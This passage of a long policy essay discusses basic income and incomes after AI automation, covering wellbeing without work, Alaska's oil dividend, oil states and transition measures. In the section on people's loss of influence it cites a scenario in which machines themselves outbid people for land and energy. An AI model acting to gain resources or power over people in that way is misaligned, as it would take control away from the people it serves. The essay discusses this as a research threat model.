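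Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021), in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, report that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives but mostly leaves their day-to-day mood unchanged. An earlier German study helps explain why. Unemployed people felt sadder than employed people during the same activities, but they spent more time on activities that people enjoy. Suppose a worker rates eight hours at work at 4 out of 10 and eight hours of leisure at 7, for an average of 5.5. An unemployed person who rates all sixteen hours at 5.5 has the same average mood, even though they enjoy their leisure less than the worker does.

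People with a guaranteed income might therefore find their days pleasant enough but still think they are not living well. Whether they would be right depends on what makes a life good.

### Games and the need to be needed

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for most people, partly because it puts them under an employer's power, so they should welcome its end. He worries more about machines taking over science, medicine and other efforts to improve the world, because people would enjoy the results but no longer contribute to them. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, but Danaher would prefer that they give up the need to be useful and turn to games and other pursuits with goals they set themselves.

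Danaher draws on Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there. A robot could put it in every time, but then the golfer would not have played golf. Games therefore leave room for human skill however good machines become. Suits was less confident that games would be enough, and his book ends with a vision of people who decide that a life of nothing but games is not worth living.

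Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme future in *Deep Utopia* (2024). If machines took only people's jobs, people would still have reasons to exercise, cook and bring up their children. But if a pill kept everyone fit and a robot were a better parent, many of those reasons would disappear too. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, with pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. People could also give each other purposes that a machine cannot take over. For example, if a woman promises to sing at her brother's wedding, only she can keep that promise, even if a robot sings better.

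Critics reply that projects people choose for themselves cannot replace being needed. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) count contributing to society among the goods that people get mostly through work, along with excellence, community and recognition. In a newspaper essay the same year, the Dalai Lama and Arthur Brooks described a widespread fear of being unneeded. They cited research in which older people who did not feel useful to others were nearly three times as likely to die early as those who did. Illness may explain part of the difference, since sick people can do less for others.

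If a nurse stays at home, patients go without care, but someone who gives up the cello usually lets nobody down. This is a serious objection to a life of solitary hobbies, but a weaker one to a life centred on close relationships. A machine may learn to do what a nurse does, but a child who wants her grandfather at the school play wants him in particular. Some people have no family like that, though, and only their colleagues and customers would notice if they didn't turn up.

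### Art without talent or an audience

People can enjoy singing without being good at it, contrary to what Keynes's remark implies. About half of American adults made or performed some kind of art in 2022, according to a survey for the National Endowment for the Arts, and most of them cannot have been unusually gifted. In a trial published in 2015, Simon Coulton and colleagues assigned 258 people over 60 in England either to a weekly singing group or to their usual activities. After three months the singers were less anxious and depressed than the others. Three months later they still reported better mental wellbeing, but by a smaller margin. The trial did not compare singing with another group activity, so a walking club might have done as much good.

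For people without jobs, finding an audience for their art is harder than finding time to make it. If each of a town's 1,000 residents wrote a three-minute song every week, hearing them all would take 50 hours a week. But if each songwriter were content with 20 listeners, each resident would need to hear only 20 songs, which takes an hour. Everyone could therefore have a small audience, though few would have a large one. Money would help too. One unemployed man in Marienthal had led a band, but his neighbours could no longer afford to pay for music.

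Chess shows that people can go on enjoying something that machines do far better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022, though many of those accounts are surely inactive, and the 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Spectators follow the players and their rivalries as well as the quality of the moves.

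The people who are best at an activity may suffer most when machines outdo them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top human faced an opponent that could not be beaten. Amateurs have less to lose, because they have always known that other people are better. A machine that also paints better changes little for someone who paints watercolours on Sundays.

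Chess has two advantages over painting. Websites match players of similar strength, so a weak player can win about half the time. Each player also needs an opponent, whereas a painter can keep painting even if nobody wants the pictures. Choirs, bands and amateur theatre groups need their members too, as a choir needs tenors. A weekly rehearsal also provides most of what Jahoda found people get from a job, including a fixed time, company and a common purpose.

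But nearly everyone who plays chess or sings in a choir today also has a job, a pension, school or a family to look after. The singing groups in Coulton's trial met for 90 minutes a week. If eight hours of regular commitments a week are enough to protect mental health, as the British study of working hours suggests, a person without a job would need about five such groups. Many people could probably manage that, but it is unclear whether unpaid commitments work as well as paid ones. It would also be much easier to skip choir practice than work, because no income depends on it.

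## Who controls the payments when workers are no longer needed?

People who fill their time with unpaid activities, such as singing in choirs, still need an income and depend on whoever provides it. If they live on a basic income and have no jobs, they can't put pressure on the government by going on strike, so they need some other form of leverage over it.

### Why governments have needed people

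Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give much the same reasons to expect that hold to weaken:

1. Governments have needed people to do the work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police.
2. This gave people power, because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. It also made people worth investing in. Schools, roads and fair courts raised output, and tax revenue with it.
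4. AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and run most of the police and army.
5. A government would then gain little by spending money on its people and risk little by neglecting them.

Suppose a child's schooling costs a government $100,000 and raises the taxes that child will later pay by $150,000. The government gains $50,000 even if it doesn't care about the child. If machines do the work the child would have grown up to do, the government loses the $100,000. A basic income brings in no revenue either, so a government that pays one must want votes or public order, or believe that paying it is right.

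Drago and Laine give an ancient example of soldiers' power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers had good weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, so power spread more widely. In the twentieth century, according to the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, taxes on the rich rose most in countries that raised mass armies. They think voters saw these taxes as fair compensation for the soldiers' sacrifice, so bargaining power may not be the whole explanation. If drones do the fighting, ordinary people will have neither the bargaining power of soldiers nor a wartime sacrifice to be compensated for.

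Pensions are good evidence against the argument. The United States spends about $1.6 trillion a year on Social Security, mostly for people who have stopped working and will never fight in a war. But pensioners vote in large numbers, younger people expect to need pensions themselves, and both groups think of the money as earned. A generation that had never worked could still vote, but it would have no record of contributions.

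### An income without a say

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would be enough. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice and for drafting and enforcing laws, and automated police could stop protests before they grew. People might live comfortably on a basic income and still lose influence. If the income only keeps up with prices while the economy grows 10% a year, recipients who start with 30% of all income have about 4.5% after 20 years. They can buy as much food as before, but others decide how to use nearly everything the economy produces. In the worst case, the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, outbid people for land and energy.

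This scenario is a possibility rather than a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who still have jobs and votes could slow that progress before they lose either.

In *Beyond Redistribution*, a post on the LPE Project blog, the legal scholar Ava Liu argues that talk of UBI makes this less likely because it presents automation as inevitable and leaves people to ask the winners for compensation. Yet managers chose to automate Amazon's warehouses and to make shoppers scan their own groceries, partly to cut labour costs. Liu accepts that a UBI would reduce inequality, but wants workers to have a say in which machines companies adopt, through unions, employee ownership and different rules on data and patents.

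Liu also suspects that companies will automate more aggressively if they know the state will support the workers they dismiss. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a UBI did not change how much each firm chose to automate, so any such effect would have to come through politics, for instance if voters objected less to layoffs. That is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it. Liu's criticism applies to any cash payment that does not change ownership, but it is hardly a reason to reject such payments.

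### What oil states show

Political scientists call a country that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil a rentier state. Many such countries are badly governed and have poor populations, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect. Oil eventually runs out and still takes some workers to extract, whereas AI keeps improving and could replace the workers too.

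Oil states differ greatly, however, in how much their people benefit from the money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor around 1970, and each country then had one autocrat for decades. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

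Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states spend on welfare when they fear being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and spent oil money on welfare to reduce its support. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because rulers usually fight them rather than buy them off. Across many countries, oil states that faced a threat to the central government had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that faced none. The results for primary schools were mixed. Countries without oil showed no such difference, probably because they couldn't afford both soldiers and schools.

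People who depended on an autocrat for an AI-funded income would be vulnerable. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt nearly impossible, and think a ruler who no longer fears the public could go back to repression. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives the opposition a cause, but that protection requires an opposition that can organise.

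Gulf states also share their wealth selectively. Citizens get free health care, subsidies and well-paid government jobs, while foreign workers, who make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population, get much less. A payment to "every member of a society" could likewise exclude residents who are not counted as members.

Norway shares its oil wealth for different reasons. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

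Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a government's revenue comes from companies rather than people. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. This share is a poor warning sign by itself, because countries with similar shares can treat their people very differently. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's, where nearly three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but its government still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs people to work. There is not yet an example of a democracy surviving when the state hardly needs its people.

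The resource curse is disputed. Most studies find that resource wealth worsens health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out that these studies usually compare countries with the same GDP per person. Because oil raises GDP, an oil state is compared with countries that grew rich through industry and typically already had better schools. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to keep dictators in power. The research therefore supports only the limited conclusion that rulers whose money doesn't depend on the public can neglect people, though they won't necessarily do so.

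### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska cut its dividend even though almost every voter gets it, which ought to make it politically safe. The state followed its dividend formula for more than three decades, according to Alaska Watchman (2026), a news site that favours larger dividends. Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the payment. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that lawmakers may ignore the formula because it is not in the constitution, according to News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget*.

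| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | About $2,350 | $1,100 | 47% |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | About $3,800 | $1,200 | 32% |

The 2017 formula figure is from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and the 2025 figure is from Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025). In April 2026, a House committee voted for roughly $3,800, while Senate leaders wanted $1,000 (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). The final $1,200 dividend includes $200 for energy costs (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

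Governors have cut dividends for opposite reasons. In 2021 the legislature approved about $1,100, but Governor Mike Dunleavy, who wanted a larger payment, vetoed all of it (Alaska Senate, *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law*). Lawmakers voted again, and residents got $1,114. Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000 per resident (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That equals about eight years of dividends at the 2026 rate, but less than three at the formula rate.

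The money kept from residents mostly pays for public services. Chilkat Valley News reports that the fund now covers 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, and that only education and health cost more than the dividend. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax. Under the governor's plan for the 2027 budget year, paying the full formula amount would have cost about $2.4 billion and left a deficit of $1.5 billion, according to the Alaska Legislature's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2026).

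Cutting an equal payment works like a tax of the same amount on everyone. In 2025 a family of four received $11,200 less than the formula would have provided, which is 28% of a $40,000 income but less than 6% of a $200,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that these cuts spare high earners, non-residents and oil companies from paying taxes.

Voters still have some influence. Chilkat Valley News notes that since 2020, dividends have been larger in election years. They averaged about $2,060 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, against $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025, although high oil prices explain part of the $3,284 paid in 2022. Alaska's experience is therefore weak evidence that governments neglect people they don't need, and better evidence that a payment set by ordinary law gets cut when budgets are tight, even if nearly everyone receives it.

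### Living on a patron and living on a state

In 1932 the Rockefeller family hired the Mexican painter Diego Rivera to paint a mural in the lobby of Rockefeller Center's main building in New York, for $21,000. Rivera included a portrait of Lenin. Nelson Rockefeller asked him to replace it with the face of an unknown man. Rivera refused but offered to add Abraham Lincoln elsewhere. In May 1933 the managers paid him the rest of his fee and ordered him to stop. Workers destroyed the mural the following February.

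A basic income would not have saved Rivera's mural, because he was paid in full and the Rockefellers owned the wall. A less famous painter who needed the next commission to pay rent would probably have painted over Lenin, and a basic income would have made it easier to refuse. It would free a poet from patrons more completely, because a poet can work without using a patron's property.

A patron can stop paying an artist over a single picture, but a government that pays everyone the same amount can single people out only by breaking its own rule or writing an exception into it. Alaska, for example, denies a year's dividend to people sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during the qualifying year. Since September 2026, people whose convictions were overturned have been able to ask the state to review the dividends they missed. If a government denied payments to its critics in the same way,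 those with no other income would be in more danger than an artist who loses a patron.

Rivera could also find someone else to pay him. He painted a new version of the mural in Mexico City in 1934, on a wall the Mexican government provided. A UBI protects artists from a patron's taste, but it makes everyone's living depend on their government, which few people can replace as easily as Rivera replaced his patron.

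### Countries with neither the jobs nor the machines

Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, of which $7 million goes on wages. An American AI company offers to do the work for $2 million, and the bank accepts. The Philippines loses the $10 million and gets nothing new to tax, because both the AI company and the bank are in the United States. A tax on AI companies' local sales would help a country that imports AI, but it would raise nothing for the Philippines from this deal.

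Mureithi writes that many people in Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines do such work, often with little social protection. In Growiec and colleagues' model, when AI income flows abroad, the country it leaves can become more equal, but only by becoming poorer.

A global basic income of $1 a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, some fourteen times what rich countries spent on official aid in 2024. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "Windfall Clause", a promise by AI companies to share any enormous profits they later make. In their example, a company gives away 1% of the part of its profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of the part between 1% and 10%. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion, or about $30 per person.

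A treaty could make sharing compulsory, but the countries with the most to share would have to join. In a 1982 treaty, governments agreed that deep-sea minerals were the common heritage of mankind and that poorer countries should benefit from mining them, but the United States never ratified the treaty.

Poorer countries could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does, without relying on anyone's generosity. But to pay each of Kenya's 57 million people $100 a year, a fund that paid out 4% annually would need about $140 billion, roughly the country's annual GDP.

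Even countries that host AI companies may hesitate to share the profits. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI to fund a UBI could fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks of machines that earn 20% a year. One reinvests all the earnings, while the other pays a quarter of them to its people and reinvests the rest. After ten years, the first has 53% more machines. If machines determine military strength, the second country has a reason to cut the payments unless both agree to make them.

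### What could protect the payments

Constitutional protection can matter a great deal, as in Alaska, where the constitution protects the fund's principal but the dividend depended on ordinary law and shrank. Keithley reports that Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans to seek an amendment on the fund and has said he would consider adding the dividend as part of a wider compromise. A version of his 2022 proposal would have made the legislature pay dividends under a formula set in ordinary law, which lawmakers could have changed. Keithley would have the constitution itself reserve half of each year's withdrawal for residents. That would pay about 29% less than the old formula on average, or roughly $2,700 when the formula would pay $3,800. It would still more than double the 2026 dividend.

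Shares in people's own names may be harder to take away than a grant, because many constitutions protect property. But shares can become worthless without being revoked. A company could halve everyone's claim by giving its founders as many new shares as already exist. Directors can also stop paying dividends, or the government can tax them heavily. Shareholders would need votes, a right to a set part of the profits and a ban on diluting their claims with new shares for founders.

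An independent fund can stop politicians from steering investments towards their friends. Alaska's separate investment corporation didn't protect the dividend, because the legislature still decides each year how to divide the money. A fund would protect recipients better if it had to pay them directly, without an annual vote. This requirement would make it harder to cut payments in an emergency, such as a war or a collapse in share prices, so it would need to allow for adjustments.

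Having several payers makes people less likely to lose their whole income at once. If one government pays all of it and has a 10% chance of stopping in the next decade, people have a 10% chance of losing everything. If four independent payers each provide a quarter and carry the same risk, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least a quarter rises to 34%. The average loss is the same in both cases. A city, a national government, a foundation and a crowd of patrons would not be independent if they all got their money from the same few AI companies, because they could all stop paying together.

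All these safeguards depend on courts whose orders the government and its police obey. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence. Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions, but don't think these would stay strong without economic power behind them. Drago and Laine would also build AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and spread control of it widely. If machines eventually do everything better than people, making people more productive will no longer protect their influence, which will depend on what they own and on rights they secured while employers and armies still needed them.

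## Getting from wages to other incomes

A country would probably need years to replace wages with other incomes, and many people could lose their jobs before the new payments were large enough to live on.

### When jobs go before the revenue comes

Suppose an insurance company dismisses ten clerks who earn $80,000 each and pays $100,000 a year for AI to do their work. It saves $700,000. If taxes on labour come to 25%, the government loses $200,000 a year. The 21% corporate tax brings back at most $147,000, and the AI company owes no profit tax until it makes a profit. The government is therefore $53,000 short before it pays the clerks any benefits. The gap is wider if the insurer spends its savings on installing the system or passes them on to customers.

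Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) warns that tax revenue could shrink as a share of the country's economy just as income support becomes more expensive.

Borrowing could cover the gap for a while. Paying $12,000 a year to five million displaced workers would cost $60 billion, less than 0.2% of US GDP, while paying everyone the same amount would cost $4.1 trillion. Late revenue is therefore mainly a problem for a universal payment. But Anthropic notes that the US may already have large deficits and recent inflation when mass displacement begins, which would limit further borrowing.

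Waiting could also make a tax on AI profits harder to pass. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that people who profit from AI may later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Nobody yet knows exactly who those people will be, so voters and companies might now accept a tax that takes effect only if AI profits pass a set level.

### One household's budget

A hypothetical insurance analyst lives alone, earns $96,000 a year and takes home about $6,000 a month. The figures below are invented but realistic for many American cities.

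| Monthly spending | With the job | After losing it and cutting back |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, property tax and home insurance | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| Health insurance | $150 | $700 |
| Food | $500 | $400 |
| Transport | $600 | $400 |
| Student loan | $350 | $350 |
| Utilities and phone | $350 | $350 |
| Everything else, including savings | $1,750 | $200 |
| Total | $6,000 | $4,700 |

Health insurance costs more because the employer used to pay most of it. A basic income of $1,000 a month leaves the analyst $3,700 short each month, so savings of $30,000 last eight months. Unemployment insurance of $600 a week for 26 weeks would make the savings last about a year.

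If the analyst sells the home and rents a flat for $1,200 a month, spending falls to $3,600 a month. A job paying $40,000 a year would bring in about $2,800 a month after today's taxes, which would be just enough with the grant. The analyst could therefore live on a lower-paid job, if someone is hiring. If thousands of analysts in the same city have to sell at once, house prices will fall and some of them will owe more than their homes are worth.

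A temporary benefit tied to past wages would help more. Brookings describes proposals to make unemployment insurance replace more of a white-collar income. At 60% of past pay, the analyst would get $4,800 a month, while a cleaner who had earned $24,000 a year would get $1,200. This gap is defensible for a year or so, because people take out mortgages based on the pay they expect, but after several years it is hard to justify giving one jobless person four times as much as another.

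Anthropic suggests moving benefits towards a common floor the longer people are out of work. The analyst could get $4,800 a month in the first year, $2,900 in the second and $1,000 from then on, which would leave time to sell the home. This wouldn't help a graduate who has never had a job, since unemployment insurance depends on a work record. For people like this, Anthropic proposes monthly payments after a documented search for work.

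### What the payment replaces

A government can make a basic income look cheaper by ending other benefits, but the people who rely on those benefits may end up with less. In 2026, a disabled American with no other income can get up to $994 a month in Supplemental Security Income, and perhaps $200 in food aid. If a basic income of $1,000 replaced both, this person would lose $194 a month. If it also replaced public health insurance, the loss could be far larger.

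A lone parent with two children and a wage of $20,000 might get about $10,000 a year in tax credits and $6,000 in food aid. Replacing these with a basic income of $12,000 for the adult alone would cost the family $4,000 a year. If each child also got $6,000, the family would gain $8,000.

In 2017 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, modelled a basic income that replaced most benefits for people of working age without raising total spending. Poverty would have risen in Britain, France and Finland, because the same money would also have gone to many people who had not needed help. Andrew Yang's plan let people choose between $1,000 a month and many of their existing benefits. This would have protected them from a direct cut, but those who relied most on benefits would have gained least.

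The safer approach is to keep payments for disability, housing and health care on top of the basic income. The government would then have to keep many of the offices and tests it had hoped to abolish.

### Rents and prices

Landlords may take part of a basic income by raising rents. Suppose a town has a fixed number of rented flats and every tenant starts getting $1,000 a month. If each tries to spend $300 of it on a better flat, rents rise by about $300. If builders add flats, rents rise by less.

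Studies of housing benefits give very different estimates of the landlords' share. Gabrielle Fack found that each extra euro of housing benefit in France raised rents by 78 cents. When Britain cut its housing benefit from 2011, Mike Brewer and colleagues found that landlords bore about 11% of the loss and tenants the rest. If the same shares applied to the $300, landlords would take between $33 and $234 of each $1,000 grant. This range is only a rough guide, because housing benefit must be spent on housing, whereas people with a basic income and no job to travel to could move somewhere cheaper.

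Other prices depend on how easily sellers can supply more. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. The money was worth about 15% of the area's yearly output, yet prices rose by only 0.1% on average, probably because local businesses had spare capacity. Deon Filmer and colleagues found that a cash programme in remote Philippine villages raised the price of fresh foods such as eggs. Stunted growth became more common among young children in families that did not qualify for the cash but paid the higher prices.

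The effect on prices also depends on how the grant is funded. A grant funded by taxes moves spending from some people to others, whereas one funded by borrowing adds to total spending. Economists at the San Francisco Federal Reserve estimated that pandemic support, much of it borrowed, may have added about three percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. Automation could make many goods cheaper, but it would not create more land in popular places.

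### Who counts as everyone

Alaska first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so someone who had been there for 21 years would have received $1,050 and a newcomer $50. In 1982 the US Supreme Court struck the plan down for treating newcomers unequally, and Alaska has paid equal dividends ever since.

A national scheme also needs a rule on whether foreigners qualify for the grant. With a $12,000 grant and a 30% tax, a citizen who earns $40,000 breaks even. A foreign nurse on the same wage who pays the tax but does not qualify for the grant loses $12,000 a year. Paying everyone from the day they arrive would be fairer to the nurse but could attract people who came for the money. A waiting period is the usual compromise.

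The Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, began a national payment in November 2025 that goes only to citizens who live there, according to NZIIA's *The Marshall Islands’ experiment with a universal basic income*. One aim is to stop people leaving, as the title of RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* indicates. The payment is $800 a year, which a worker earning $11 an hour in the United States would make in less than two weeks of full-time work. Marshallese citizens can work there without a visa, so the payment is unlikely to keep many of them at home.

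Some proposals also exclude people with high incomes. Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna have proposed a $3,000 payment for every person in households earning up to $150,000. The ITSA Foundation, which campaigns for basic income, reports that the payment would phase out over the next $10,000 of income. If that applied to a family of four, they would lose $12,000 in payments when their pay rose from $150,000 to $160,000, leaving them $2,000 poorer.

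### Anthropic's three stages

Anthropic's framework matches its measures to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, simpler job licensing and tax credits for keeping staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries and monthly payments to people whose insurance has run out |
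| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support, new taxes and possibly a basic income, a public fund or shares in AI companies |

The investment accounts come first because they take a long time to grow. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that becomes about $3,380 by age 18, and withdrawing 4% a year would provide only about $135 annually. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would do little for someone who loses a job soon.

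If unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to slow the replacement of workers. These would have to apply to all firms, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Anthropic expects to phase out early measures that tie incomes more closely to jobs, such as a tax credit for keeping staff, because they could become harmful if most jobs were going to disappear.

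The boundary of the last stage is vague because it depends on which past peak in unemployment counts. The highest monthly US rate since 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, but economists estimate that the rate was about 25% in 1933. At 20%, some 34 million Americans would be out of work, but a basic income would be considered only if the 2020 peak were the threshold. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for this stage. It also bases its advice on AI that already exists or should arrive within about a year, so the framework could soon be outdated.

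When the framework appeared in June 2026, unemployment was 4.3%, as Fortune (2026) reported. By November it had fallen to 4.0%.

### What should start the payments

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once disruption passes set thresholds. Energy Connects' *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* reports that the company would track AI's effects on wages and unemployment. An automatic start would save time. Anthropic notes that in past recessions, the existing trigger for longer unemployment insurance often came late and Congress had to pass emergency extensions.

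Benefit triggers designed for recessions may fail if jobs disappear permanently. Under the standard US rule, a state extends unemployment insurance when the share of insured workers claiming it is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the previous two years. If that share jumps from 3% to 5.5% and stays there, the extension ends after about two years because the share is no longer higher than in the previous two. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed paying people automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. A rise of 0.4 points a year wouldn't trigger these payments, even if it took unemployment from 4% to 8% over a decade. Unemployment did rise enough to meet Sahm's condition in 2024, but no recession followed.

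Pay can fall without the unemployment rate rising. Suppose 100 workers each earn $80,000, and 20 of them lose their jobs and quickly find others at $40,000. Unemployment doesn't change, but the group's total pay falls by 10%. The rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. The US labour force shrank by a million people in the year to November 2026. If they had all been counted as unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6% instead of 4.0%, though the true effect is probably smaller.

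Anthropic would also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income. Labour's share is a poor trigger by itself, since it can fall while pay rises. Average pay can also mislead, because huge salaries for a few AI engineers could hide losses elsewhere. A better trigger might be the share of working-age adults whose yearly earnings, after inflation, have fallen by a quarter or more. This would count both dismissed workers and those who took worse jobs. It would miss graduates who never found a first job, so it would need to be used with the youth employment rate.

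A trigger should not require proof that AI caused the job loss. A bank that dismisses 200 clerks after a merger, a bad year and the introduction of a new AI system may not know how many of them AI replaced. OpenAI has suggested extra help for workers in particular industries. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that this resembles Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct US programme for workers harmed by foreign trade, whose strict rules limited who could get help.

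The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, is designing "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes, so individual workers would not have to prove anything. It is one of 14 projects that received grants in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), with results due in 2027.

### Starting small

Mureithi reports that Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that campaigns for basic income, wants a secure income in place before a labour market crisis. One way to do this is to start with a small payment and raise it. Paying every American $100 a month would cost $408 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP, and raising the monthly payment by $100 each year would bring it to $1,000 in the tenth year. The government could build the payment system and watch what happened to rents and work before the sums became large. But someone who lost a job in the first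 year would get only $100 a month, so the country would still need separate help for displaced workers.

Taiwan has repeatedly given its residents small cash payments without making them permanent. They received NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 (a little over US$300) in 2025, according to *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (Prochazka, 2026). By July 2026, a bill for another NT$10,000 payment, which would cost NT$236 billion, was in committee. Paying NT$10,000 every month would cost NT$2.8 trillion a year, close to the central government's entire budget.

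The Marshall Islands makes regular payments to people who enrol. Johnson's *Marshall Islands abuzz over 'UBI'* reports that the first instalment was $201.92 and came from a trust fund that the US government paid into. The fund provides $6.6 million a quarter, which is $200 each for the 33,000 people who had enrolled by September 2025, but only $165 each for the 40,000 whom RNZ later reported. According to the Marianas Business Journal, the payment did fall, and the World Bank added $1.6 million a quarter for the rest of the budget year to restore it. Fixing the total protects the budget, but each person's payment then falls as more people enrol.

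A country could also start by paying one group. Ireland chose artists, but officials have to decide who counts as an artist, and a scheme for artists has no obvious next group. Age is easier to check, and a government could extend a scheme based on age by adding one year of age at a time. In 2019 the South Korean province of Gyeonggi began paying its 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter.

The first US scheme for workers displaced by AI is tiny. According to the ITSA Foundation, two nonprofits plan to pay 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year. Their initial $300,000 is enough for 25 people if they spend nothing on administration. They hope to distribute $3 million, some of it from AI companies. That would be enough to pay 250 people for a year.

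### Governments and voters in late 2026

No large country has adopted a basic income because of AI, although some ministers have become more open to the idea. At a government summit on 2 November, a journalist asked Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need one if AI took jobs. Merz, whose party usually says no, said he had long been reserved about the idea and saw many drawbacks. He did not propose a payment, but said AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about such questions in the coming years (Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*).

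Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in March that a basic income could be part of the solution, but warned that people could not watch videos at home endlessly "without going mad" (osna.fm). By October he had dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded, but still wanted to examine the concept, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He would pay for retraining with growth and taxes on AI revenue, and says Merz agrees that the money has to come first. This is prudent, but it offers little to people who lose their jobs before the growth arrives. Experts quoted in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) warned that an AI tax would threaten medium-sized firms and make Germany less competitive.

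In Britain, the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January that industries that disappear would need a soft landing, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining. Government policy has since moved in another direction. In November the government backed a review by the former minister Alan Milburn that proposes a means-tested allowance for young people, with obligations (Lee, 2026, *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*). In the United States, a White House spokesman answered a call for a federal guaranteed income by saying that "Americans don't need handouts", according to the ITSA Foundation.

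Voters are divided on basic income, and more cautious when a concrete plan is on the ballot. In German surveys from 2016 to 2018, roughly half of respondents supported a basic income, but in October 2025 about 63% of voters in Hamburg rejected even a publicly funded trial. Swiss voters rejected a national basic income in 2016 by 77% to 23%.

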